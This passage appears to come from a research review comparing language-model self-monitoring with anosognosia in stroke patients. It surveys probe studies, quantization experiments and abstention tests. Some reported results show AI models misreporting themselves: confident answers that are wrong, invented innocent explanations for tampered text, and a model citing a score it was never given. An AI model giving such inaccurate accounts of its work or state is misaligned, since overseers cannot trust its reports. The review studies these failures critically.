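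But these models agree on about 80% of the factual questions, meaning both get them right or both get them wrong, so signs of difficulty in one model also predict the other's errors. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions that only one model answered correctly. On these, a model's own states predicted its factual errors better than other models' states did, though still not its mathematical errors. The advantage was only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, when the comparison included a larger model. Their figures also imply that the probes on the models' own states scored below 0.6. They had trained the probes on all the questions, most of which the models agreed on, so these results probably understate the private information.

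Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison using the models' internal states early in their reasoning, before they had committed to an answer. Across questions, these states added little to a baseline that included difficulty. But they separated right from wrong attempts at the same question, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

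### Wrong answers that come from familiar associations

Even if a model has an internal signal that its answers don't reveal, that signal may not track truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned. They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for people's parents, spouses and birth dates, then blocked each model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if it depended on the name more than right answers did on average, and "unassociated" otherwise.

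Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", for example, so a model may say that Obama was born there and not in Honolulu. That would be an associated error. A model that has learned nothing about a person and produces a plausible answer anyway makes an unassociated one. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROCs for telling each kind of error from right answers were:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
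|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Internal state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes in the first three rows did better than chance on associated errors, but even an AUROC of 0.69 may not reflect truth. By definition, every associated error depended on the name more than the average right answer did. If half of the right answers fall below that average, a probe that measured only this dependence would perfectly separate that half from the associated errors and do no better than chance on the other half, giving an AUROC of about 0.75.

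The definition also guarantees some resemblance between associated errors and right answers, since both depend on the name. However, Cheang and colleagues also disturbed the internal states at the name and at the last token, which were not used in the classification. These states mattered about as much for associated errors as for right answers, so the resemblance does not come only from the definition.

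Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, but the share rose to about 29% for questions about the most popular people. A probe tested mostly on obscure subjects will therefore score higher than it would on the subjects people usually ask about.

### Separating truth from opinion

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether probes read the model's own opinion of its answer. Opinion and correctness usually agree, so a probe trained on one will also predict the other. To separate them, Lu asked models whether they believed their answers were correct, and sorted the answers into four groups:

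- A: right, and the model says it is right
- B: right, but the model says it is wrong
- C: wrong, but the model says it is right
- D: wrong, and the model says it is wrong

Groups B and C help distinguish the two explanations because the signal should rank B above C if it tracks correctness, and C above B if it tracks the model's opinion. Group C also most closely resembles denial.

The answers came from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some answers were solutions to mathematics problems, and the rest named the actor who had played a certain film character. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and took one of each. Lu kept a pair only if the model, when asked about its belief, gave "yes" a probability of at least 70% or at most 30% for both answers. Lu took the internal state from the answer's last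 token, before the model had seen the question about its belief.

If each letter now stands for the average internal state of its group, the three directions are:

mixed = A − D

opinion = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

truth = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

The opinion direction is the average of two differences between endorsed and rejected answers, one calculated for right answers and one for wrong answers. The truth direction is the average of two differences between right and wrong answers, one calculated for endorsed answers and one for rejected answers. The mixed direction is the sum of the other two.

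Suppose that an internal state has only two numbers, and that the averages are A = (4, 8), B = (4, 2), C = (2, 8) and D = (2, 2). The first number depends on whether the answer is right, and the second on whether the model endorses it. The mixed direction is then (2, 6), the opinion direction (0, 6) and the truth direction (2, 0). To score a new answer, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

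| New answer | State | Mixed | Opinion | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, rejected (B) | (4, 2) | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right, rejected (B) | (5, 5) | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong, endorsed (C) | (2, 8) | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| Wrong, endorsed (C) | (3, 4) | 30 | 24 | 6 |

There are four ways to pair a B answer with a C answer. The mixed direction gives the wrong answer the higher score in three of them, so its AUROC is 0.75 for opinion and 0.25 for correctness. The truth direction ranks all four pairs correctly. In this example the model contains a signal of correctness, but the mixed direction does not reveal it because opinion has a larger effect on the internal state.

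### What carried over from one subject to another

Lu built the directions on mathematics and tested them on films, then did the reverse, for a total of eight tests across four models. The opinion direction scored above chance in all eight, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The truth direction's AUROCs for correctness were all below chance, from 0.17 to 0.44. It tended to give higher scores to wrong answers the model endorsed than to right answers the model rejected.

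Lu also built a direction in the usual way, from right and wrong answers alone. In every test, it too favoured the endorsed wrong answers, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87. Answer probability and length did not explain the difference between the truth and opinion directions, and the difference also appeared on two multiple-choice datasets.

These results are compatible with the high AUROCs of earlier probes, because a signal of opinion misleads only where opinion and correctness conflict.

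The truth direction also did poorly within single subjects, scoring below 0.5 in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where it scored 0.69, slightly higher than the opinion direction. So a model can apparently contain a separate signal of correctness for one subject, though the same direction scored only 0.22 on films.

Lu's figures allow for a small transferable sign of error even when a model endorses its wrong answer. In an analysis of all four groups, the coefficients imply that endorsed right answers scored higher on the truth direction than endorsed wrong ones in all eight tests, by roughly 0.03 to 0.5 standard deviations. But this difference could also reflect the model's opinion. A model may endorse its right answers more firmly than its wrong ones, say at 95% instead of 75%, and sorting opinions into yes and no misses how firmly the model holds them.

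### Probes that fail on other datasets

Orgad and colleagues found that probes transfer poorly to other kinds of task, which counts against a general signal of error. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on each of seven datasets and found that most did much worse on the others. Probes trained on any of three general-knowledge datasets worked on the other two, but those trained on biology or mathematics did not transfer. Probes trained on six datasets still transferred poorly to the seventh.

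Azizian and colleagues explain this by saying that the probes' directions are nearly at right angles. They measured the overlap by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle, and most pairs scored below 0.5. That is a loose standard for "nearly at right angles", because in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model, two random directions would nearly always score within 0.05 of zero. Directions with a similarity of 0.3 would therefore have a good deal in common.

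Some of the failures may also come from training probes on a single dataset. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models. Transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over a simple baseline on new datasets, while probes on a Gemma and a Qwen model lost all of it.

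The most impressive transfer involves statements that researchers wrote themselves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that Marks and Tegmark (2023) had trained on true and false statements about cities. On negated statements about Spanish translations, the probes were right 96% and 99% of the time, while a classifier that used only the wording was right 50% of the time, so the probes rely on more than the wording. But models probably know most such simple facts, so their opinion of a statement will nearly always match the truth.

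A probe can score almost perfectly by detecting a feature that only correlates with truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers separated simple true statements from false ones almost perfectly. On negated versions of the statements, their AUROC was near 0, meaning that they classified true statements as false and vice versa. Probes on middle layers did not have this problem.

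Better transfer would not answer Lu's objection in any case, because opinion was what transferred best.

### Detecting an error and using the signal

Even a genuine signal of error would be implicit knowledge only if the model used it. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for such a signal in models' written solutions to mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe predicted which solutions were wrong with an AUROC of 0.95. Expressed confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

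After the first step of a solution, the probe scored 0.79, while a classifier that read only the text of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals what it has detected. But the model's internal state at that point also reflects the problem, which the classifier did not see, so the gap may come partly from the probe picking up how hard the problem is.

They then tried to improve the model's answers by having the probe choose among 12 solutions to each problem. Qwen2.5-3B got 62% right this way, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the probe did no better than a random choice. About 90% of the problems had at least one right solution among the 12, so a probe that could spot errors in individual solutions should have done much better. This suggests that the 0.95 is due in large part to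 differences between problems, although wrong solutions got somewhat higher error scores than right ones to the same problem.

Three more methods failed. Removing the probe's direction from the internal states changed accuracy by −6 to +4 percentage points. Asking the model to revise the solutions that the probe had flagged did not help. Neither did copying internal states from a correct solution into a new attempt, and blending the two sets of states equally reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero. Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal".

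The failures show that the signal is not an easy way to repair the reasoning, but they don't show that it has no effect on the model. Recognising a deficit doesn't necessarily fix it, since a patient who fully accepts that an arm is paralysed still cannot lift it. The signal might still make the model less confident or more likely to decline to answer, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

### Which claims of hidden knowledge survive

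Defenders of hidden knowledge can object that Lu's conflict cases are unusual. They come from questions where a model gave inconsistent answers and then judged them confidently, and for OLMo-3-7B only 362 of 5,549 mathematics questions qualified. Keeping only confident judgements also favours the opinion signal, though most of the pattern remained when less confident ones were included. In many cases the model also did the opposite of denying an error, by rejecting a right answer. On films, Llama-3.1-8B rejected two thirds of its right answers and endorsed only about a tenth of its wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B fits the comparison with patients better, since it endorsed three quarters of its wrong mathematics answers.

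The results also may not hold for models much larger than 14 billion parameters, or for signals that a single direction can't capture. But each question appeared with one right and one wrong answer, so question difficulty does not explain the results.

Another reply is that probes can predict errors before the model answers, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues showed. Such a probe can't be measuring the model's approval of a particular answer, but it could still be measuring confidence about the subject, which is how they suggest interpreting the direction their probe uses. One of the highest scores for a wrong answer was for a question about A. A. Milne's year of birth, which the model put ten years too late. Among right answers, questions about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest.

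Good evidence shows that a model's internal states contain information about its likely errors, and that a little of this information is specific to the model. Internal states can also reveal that a model has nothing to recall about a subject, even when it gives a definite answer. This is the best candidate for hidden knowledge, but the internal states contain only a sign that the model is guessing. The probability the model assigns to its answer reveals nearly as much. Cheang and colleagues also did not ask the models how confident they were, so the models may not have been denying anything.

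Much less evidence supports the claim that a model contains a signal that its answer is wrong while firmly endorsing that answer. The best evidence comes from one model on one subject.

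## Impairing a model on purpose and asking about the impairment

Researchers can give a language model a lasting deficit by degrading it, then ask the model whether anything is wrong and check its internal states for a trace of the damage. Such a deficit is more like paralysis, which persists and affects everything a patient tries to do with the arm, than a single wrong answer is. This design comes closest to studies of stroke patients. It also has an advantage over them, because researchers can ask an intact copy of the model the same questions, while neurologists cannot examine the same patient without the stroke.

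### Rounding a model's weights

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, impaired models by quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights (its learned parameters) with fewer bits. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, an 8-bit number has 256, and a 4-bit number has 16. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7. Sixteen evenly spaced values across that range are 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.234 rounds to 0.2. With 256 values the spacing is about 0.006, so rounding hardly changes the weight.

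They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They quantized the models by plain rounding to the nearest value and by GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to limit the damage. They asked each version whether anyone had modified it internally, whether its weights were quantized, and how many bits its weights had. Each question came in 240 wordings, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

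The answers were unreliable even at 16 bits, so only changes from that baseline are informative. The answers did not change meaningfully at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B answered much as before. Results varied widely between quantization methods.

Izawa and colleagues attribute the changes at 4 bits to severe loss of ability rather than awareness of it, but their benchmark scores don't fit this explanation well. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Qwen3-8B lost an average of only 1.3 points at 4 bits. Qwen3-32B lost 15.7, yet its answers about quantization hardly changed. A collapse in performance therefore probably doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often.

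Watching a video of themselves has restored awareness in some patients, so Izawa and colleagues also showed each model one of its own answers to an ordinary question before asking about its condition. This didn't consistently help. But a video shows a patient that their arm doesn't move, while the models' text contained almost no sign of the damage. The researchers fed answers from the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions into the 16-bit model and trained a probe on its internal states to identify which version had written each answer. The probe was right less than 40% of the time, where chance is 33%, so we could hardly expect a model to diagnose itself from such text.

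### A trace that probes can find

The models' internal states were very different. Izawa and colleagues gave the three versions of each model identical prompts and trained a probe on those states to tell the versions apart. Before the first quantized layer, the probe did no better than chance. Immediately after it, accuracy at the last token of the prompt was nearly 100%, and it stayed above 80% through the final layers.

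They then trained the models to report this trace. For each model, they added one small set of extra weights, shared by all three versions, and trained only those weights. Every version got the same prompts, with its true bit-width as the target answer, so only differences inside the versions could indicate the right answer. All four models learned to state their bit-width correctly every time, even for wordings left out of the training. When they repeated the training on two of the models, using three identical 16-bit copies instead of the three versions, accuracy stayed at chance, so the successful models must have been using the trace.

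But they had learned something very narrow. The same extra weights failed on models quantized by a method not used in training, and all the 8-bit versions gave their bit-width as 16. Even changing how many weights GPTQ rounded as a group sharply reduced accuracy. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem.

The training also made the models more likely to say that they were quantized or modified, but this happened in the 16-bit versions too. A model could therefore give its bit-width correctly without reliably answering the simpler question of whether it was quantized. It had apparently learned which label went with which trace without learning much about what the label meant.

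### Whether the trace is knowledge of a deficit

The probe had an advantage over the models because it was trained on all three versions and only had to learn how they differed. A 4-bit model has only its own internal states, and it may not detect anything unusual in them because it has no record of what they were like at 16 bits. A stroke patient, by contrast, has decades of experience with a working arm.

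In another experiment, Izawa and colleagues trained the 16-bit models to recognise quantization from text, and the models did much better when they could compare answers. They named the right bit-width only 35% to 39% of the time from a single answer. When they were given answers from all three versions and asked to pick the one with a particular bit-width, they were right 61% to 63% of the time, mainly because they could pick out the 4-bit answer. Izawa and colleagues suggest teaching a model what its unquantized state is like so that it could detect departures from it. That would be a fairer test of self-monitoring, though the model would still rely on a reference someone had given it.

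A more basic problem is that the trace need not reflect worse performance. The probes easily identified the 8-bit GPTQ models, yet these models scored within 0.4 points of the originals on both benchmarks. If one of them had answered that it worked as well as before, the answer would have been correct. The trace shows only that the weights have changed. A brain scan can likewise show damage that has no noticeable effect on the patient's abilities.

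The questions had the same problem. Asking a model how many bits its weights have is more like asking a stroke patient which artery is blocked than asking them to lift an arm. Even patients who fully acknowledge their paralysis may not know which artery it is. It would have been better to ask the model how well it expected to do on a test it had become worse at.

The best candidate for such a question was the 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B made by plain rounding, which lost 43 of its 69 points on MMLU-Pro. Izawa and colleagues asked this version about its condition but probed only models quantized with GPTQ, the least damaging method. The rounded version might also have been too impaired to understand the questions, a familiar problem with confused patients.

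The study therefore shows that models can contain a clear trace of a change without reporting it, but not that they contain information about a loss of ability or deny such a loss.

### Photographs that are hard to see

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, came closer to measuring a loss of ability, by degrading the images given to models instead of the models themselves. Qwen2-VL-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters and accepts images and text, had to identify the food in each of 100 photographs from four options and state its confidence. It received each photograph in its original form and with six kinds of degradation, such as blur, glare and darkness, each at three levels.

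The model's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. In severe darkness it was right only 22% of the time, slightly less than guessing would achieve, but its stated confidence was still 0.87. Ferdous also measured the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. In most conditions this separated right answers from wrong ones far better than stated confidence did. The AUROCs for some of the conditions were:

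| Photographs | Wrong answers per 100 | Stated confidence | Word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Severe blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate darkness | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe loss of detail | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe darkness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The two most striking results come from different conditions. In severe darkness, where the model was most overconfident, the word probabilities were no longer a good guide either. Their 95% interval (0.48 to 0.75) included chance, and stated confidence did slightly better. So when the model had lost most of its ability, it showed little sign of hidden knowledge. The average word probability also fell by only 0.057, although accuracy fell by 77 percentage points.

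In the milder conditions the word probabilities did well, but there were few errors to detect. Six conditions had a single wrong answer, and two had none. An AUROC of 0.92 for the original photographs means that the one wrong answer had a lower probability than about 91 of the 99 right ones. Ferdous calls the difference between the two measures statistically robust in four conditions, but each of those had only one error. The intervals look narrow because they come from resampling the data, which can only draw the same error again. The conditions with seven to 13 errors are more convincing and suggest a real gap.

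The stated numbers may also be weak evidence of what the model could report, because the prompt included a sample reply with a confidence of 85 and the model may have imitated it. Ferdous acknowledges that the prompt could be partly responsible.

The second model, SmolVLM, gave a usable confidence figure in only one of 15 attempts, so there was no self-report to compare with its word probabilities. Those probabilities were a weaker guide than Qwen2-VL's, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.96. In severe darkness, its accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and the AUROC was 0.54. This result supports the finding that word probabilities fail in darkness, but it can't support the claim that they contain information the model's words conceal.

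#### A larger model and a different score

Even the 22% figure is doubtful. In a follow-up dated one day later, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), the same model got 60% right at the same level of darkness. The follow-up accepted replies that named the food without the requested "Answer:" label, so the earlier study probably marked many right answers wrong because of their format. That could also explain part of the drop in AUROC, since confident right answers would have counted as errors.

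The follow-up compared a 2-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one, both at 4 bits. The average AUROC of the word probabilities rose from 0.80 in the smaller model to 0.98 in the larger, while that of stated confidence rose only from 0.61 to 0.69. The gap was therefore wider in the larger model. This is some evidence that the gap is not just a weakness of very small models, though many conditions again had few errors.

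### Whether confidence falls with ability

The follow-up also tested how quantization affects a model's confidence, which is closer to the clinical question than asking the model about bits. Reducing the small model from 16 to 4 bits lowered its accuracy only from 90.4% to 88.8%, but lowered the AUROC of its word probabilities from 0.95 to 0.80. If that result is typical, quantization can damage the signal that would reveal errors more than it damages the ability.

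That result may not be typical. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions at about 5 bits of precision and at 16. Across four subjects, the AUROCs of its word probabilities ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 at 5 bits and from 0.64 to 0.68 at 16. Cacioli used a much larger sample, but also a milder impairment, since 5 bits preserves more precision than 4.

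A model can also get worse without becoming less confident. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters whose probability-based confidence averaged 68% at 16 bits, although only 49% of its answers were right. At 4 bits its accuracy dropped but its confidence did not, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.18 to 0.33. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that average confidence usually fell slightly at 4 bits, so the small model is an extreme case.

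When a model loses an ability but its confidence stays the same, the result looks like anosognosia. Here, though, the confidence is computed from the model's probabilities, where researchers usually look for hidden knowledge. If the probabilities don't reflect the loss either, the model resembles the many patients who deny their paralysis and show no implicit awareness of it. A probe might still find a sign of the loss elsewhere in the model's internal states.

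### Removing the image altogether

Researchers can easily produce total loss of vision in a model that accepts images by asking about a picture without attaching one. In *MIRAGE* (2026), most models answered 90% to 100% of such questions confidently, describing things they could not have seen. This behavior can be compared to Anton's syndrome, in which blind patients deny that they are blind.

These models must have contained the information that there was no image, because nothing in their input represented one. They evidently did not use it in their answers. However, the question implied that there was an image, and a model may go along with a false assumption that it would correct if asked about it directly. Patients with Anton's syndrome, by contrast, deny their blindness even when a doctor asks whether they can see.

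In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a related trace when the image was present. They labelled an answer as a mirage if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image, and as genuine if the model without the image replied that it could not tell. In two models, probes on internal states distinguished the two kinds of answer better than chance. But a model can use an X-ray and still give the answer it would have given without it, so some answers labelled as mirages may be genuine. The labels also depend on whether the model gives an answer without the image or replies that it cannot tell, so the probes may partly detect which questions are easy to guess.

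Hardly anyone has damaged a model and then asked about the specific ability it lost. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) includes one example, from a Llama model that researchers had damaged to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. The model replied that it was familiar with the story of Cinderella, breaking off partway through the name, but produced only fragments when asked to tell it. The example was chosen as an illustration, and it isn't clearly a denial, because people with aphasia often know a story well but can't find the words to tell it.

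### Brief alterations with a sham condition

Izawa and colleagues' models had no unaltered state to compare with their altered one. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) instead briefly changed the internal state at one layer while a model processed a prompt, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. In sham runs the model got the same question but no alteration, so a model that always answered "yes" would score at chance. In some trials the alteration ended before the model read the question, so it had both altered and normal states available.

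None of the eight models, which had up to 15 billion parameters, could reliably tell real alterations from shams. For two of them, the AUROC over 11,216 pairs of trials was 0.5007, where chance is 0.5. The other six had far fewer usable trials, but none was clearly above chance. Probes on the first two models detected the alteration with 96% and 75% accuracy, where chance is 50%. When applied to later layers, the probes made no errors on a small test set. As in the quantization study, models could be trained to report the impairment. One model trained to do this was right on all 100 altered trials and all 100 shams, although its training had not included those particular alterations.

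Qwen2.5-7B provides the closest parallel to implicit awareness. Its answer on every usable trial was that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.86 on sham trials and 0.62 on trials with an alteration. The AUROC was 0.65, so confidence on a single trial was far from a reliable sign of whether the model had been altered. The lower confidence resembles the hesitation over sentences about disability in patients who deny their paralysis.

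That difference may have a simpler cause. The alteration also changed which words the model was likely to produce, and this disturbance might lower the confidence it states in any answer. Ferrara could have tested this by asking how confident the model was that Paris is in France. If its stated confidence dropped equally for that answer, the alteration would have disturbed the model without giving it any knowledge of its impairment.

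Even if an impaired model correctly answers "yes", it may not have detected the impairment itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated Lindsey's experiment of injecting concepts into models' internal states. Two models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, often reported the injections and rarely reported one when nothing unusual had happened. But they also reported injections when the researchers had only written in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. When the researchers added "manipulated prompt" as a possible answer, the models still could not distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. They may have been responding to anything unusual, which would be a poor way to detect a permanent deficit that affects every prompt alike.

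### Invented explanations

Patients who fail to move an arm often explain the failure away, as Mrs M. did when she said she hadn't wanted to point. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, found something similar in language models. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "rowboat", and the model had to continue from there. The models reported a substitution in fewer than 0.1% of their replies. In some replies they gave innocent explanations instead. One model said it had been trying to be playful, and another apologised for its mistake.

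In all 19 models, the words after a substitution were, on average, less predictable to the model than those in a normal answer. Cetoli takes this as a sign that the models registered the tampering internally. But any model would find the next words harder to predict after a misplaced "rowboat", even if it had not written the sentence. The models also had no reason to suspect tampering, and their own error was a sensible guess. Mrs M. had much better evidence against her explanation, because her arm had been paralysed for days.

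## Whether models act on the internal signal

A patient who denies a paralysis but lifts a tray by the middle is acting on information they don't report. A language model could do something similar by declining a question it would probably get wrong, passing it to someone else, or changing its answer. These choices are the closest counterpart to the two-handed tasks because they can show that a model uses information rather than merely containing it.

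Habit could explain some of these choices, as it could in patients. A model can learn during training to decline some kinds of questions, regardless of what its internal states indicate about a particular question.

### Declining to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests in four phases whether abstention depends on confidence. In the first phase, GPT-4o and three other models answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and could not abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match each model's accuracy on separate questions. They also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

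In the second phase, GPT-4o saw the same questions with a fifth option, to decline, and the prompt included a warning that some might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions. Its probability-based confidence from the first phase predicted which questions it declined, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how well Wikipedia covered it. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline.

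Abstention followed confidence but raised accuracy only slightly. GPT-4o was right on 64% of questions when it had to answer them all, and on 69% of those it answered when it could decline. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 for correctness, so declining the 57% of questions with the lowest confidence should have raised its accuracy above 90%. Either GPT-4o used the signal poorly or the signal changed once it could decline. The signal did change somewhat, since GPT-4o's top-ranked answer among the four options was different on 18% of the questions.

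The third phase tested whether changing a model's internal confidence signal changes how often it declines to answer. It used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal states researchers can alter. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions that Gemma had answered with high confidence and 25 that it had answered with low confidence. All 50 answers were right, so the two groups did not differ in correctness. The researchers subtracted one group's average internal state from the other's, then used the difference to shift Gemma's internal states towards high or low confidence on 500 new questions. Gemma declined 28% of these without the shift, 7% when shifted towards high confidence, and 66.5% when shifted towards low confidence.

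Something along this direction evidently controls abstention, but it may not be purely confidence in the answer. The researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the fifth option, so they built the direction partly from Gemma's tendency to decline. The average gap differed by 0.50 between the two groups, of which 0.35 came from the answer and 0.15 from the fifth option, although the five probabilities can't vary independently because they must add up to 1. Using a direction from the first phase, which had no fifth option, would have been a cleaner test.

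In the last phase, the prompt told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Models declined more as the threshold rose, but they did not follow it closely. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was roughly

threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction would have answered at every threshold up to 80%. GPT-4o even declined 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%, as Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so it should have declined almost none.

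#### Confidence without extra access to correctness

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether anything besides low confidence led Gemma to abstain when its answer would have been wrong. They trained a probe to predict correctness from Gemma's internal state just before it answered, then removed the part of the probe's prediction that the two confidence measures could explain. The remainder predicted abstention at about chance (AUROC 0.51). This agrees with Lu's finding that the signal that carries over between subjects is the model's assessment of its answer. The test was not very sensitive, though, because even the full probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59.

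A model that is confident in a wrong answer will tend to give that answer, just as a patient who is sure that both hands work will tend to try to use both.

One result comes closer to showing implicit knowledge. In all four models, stated confidence and probability-based confidence each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other. Among questions with the same stated confidence, the models more often declined those where their answer had a lower probability, so they were apparently acting on information that their stated confidence left out. However, stated confidence was a rough measure with ten levels, and adding a second measure of the same thing usually improves a prediction even if the models have no hidden knowledge.

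### Passing the question to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed a method from research on animals, which cannot report their confidence but can skip a trial they are unsure about. In the Delegate Game, a model sees 50 earlier questions and whether a teammate got each one right. For each new question, it then either answers or delegates to the teammate, without ever having to rate its confidence. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible.

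Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, and could check whether they delegated the ones they had got wrong. A model might do that just by recognising questions that look hard, so Ackerman controlled for each question's topic, its length, how hard people found it, and, where possible, the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer.

Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation between whether a model had answered a question correctly before and whether it chose to answer it was at most 0.3. Many models had a correlation clearly above zero on some sets, but few did on all four. Newer models tended to do better. When Ackerman replaced past correctness with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the options, the correlation reached almost 0.5 for the best model. This second measure is a fairer test of whether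 a model uses its confidence, since that confidence may be a poor guide to the truth.

The models gained little from this. Suppose a model and its teammate can each answer half of the questions, independently. A model that knew exactly which ones it would get right could answer those and delegate the rest, and the team would score 75%. In practice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team beat the better of its two members, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. Most teams did substantially worse than their better member. Some models rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were especially inclined to answer themselves. Models also relied on misleading cues. For example, several delegated questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those.

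In the most relevant comparison, reported in an appendix, Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were that they would get each question right. In most cases, their choices in the game followed the probabilities of their answers more closely than these ratings did, and the ratings depended more on how hard the question looked. This resembles the patients whose grip reflects the paralysis better than their answers do. But the two prompts differed in more than the type of response, because only the game prompt included 50 earlier questions. The models also weren't denying a deficit, as the patients do.

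The reasons models gave for their choices were a poor guide to what they did. Claude Opus 4.1 received no feedback on its earlier answers, yet it explained its decisions by citing its score, once as 22% and once as 64%.

#### Avoiding an earlier answer

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model receives a question it answered earlier, but not the answer it gave. The prompt states, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and requests a different one. For comparison, a neutral prompt states that the answer was lost and requests a new choice. The score is the increase in changed answers over the neutral prompt, divided by the largest increase possible. A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 44% after the "wrong answer" prompt scores 24/80, or 0.3.

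Many models scored above zero, but even the best made only about half of the changes they should have. With four options, picking at random would have changed 75% of the answers, and every model changed far fewer. Ackerman considered random choice, a preference for implausible options, and noisier answers as other explanations for the results. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models with results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these could explain.

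Another possible explanation is that a model told that an earlier answer was wrong infers that the obvious option is wrong, since most test-takers would have picked it. This requires no knowledge of its own answer. Telling the model that somebody else's answer was wrong would test this. The game also can't show whether the model would have detected an error by itself, because the model is told that it made one.

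### Changing an answer after endorsing it

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions, and it got 75.5% right. They then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether it was correct, and asked for a second answer. Gemma said that 98% of its right answers were correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

When Gemma rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always gave a different one (97%). More surprisingly, it also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just endorsed (more than 300), but it hardly ever changed a right answer. Its revisions therefore distinguished some wrong answers from right ones, even though it had endorsed both. This is probably the result in this area most like the behavior of a patient who insists that both hands work and then picks up a tray with one.

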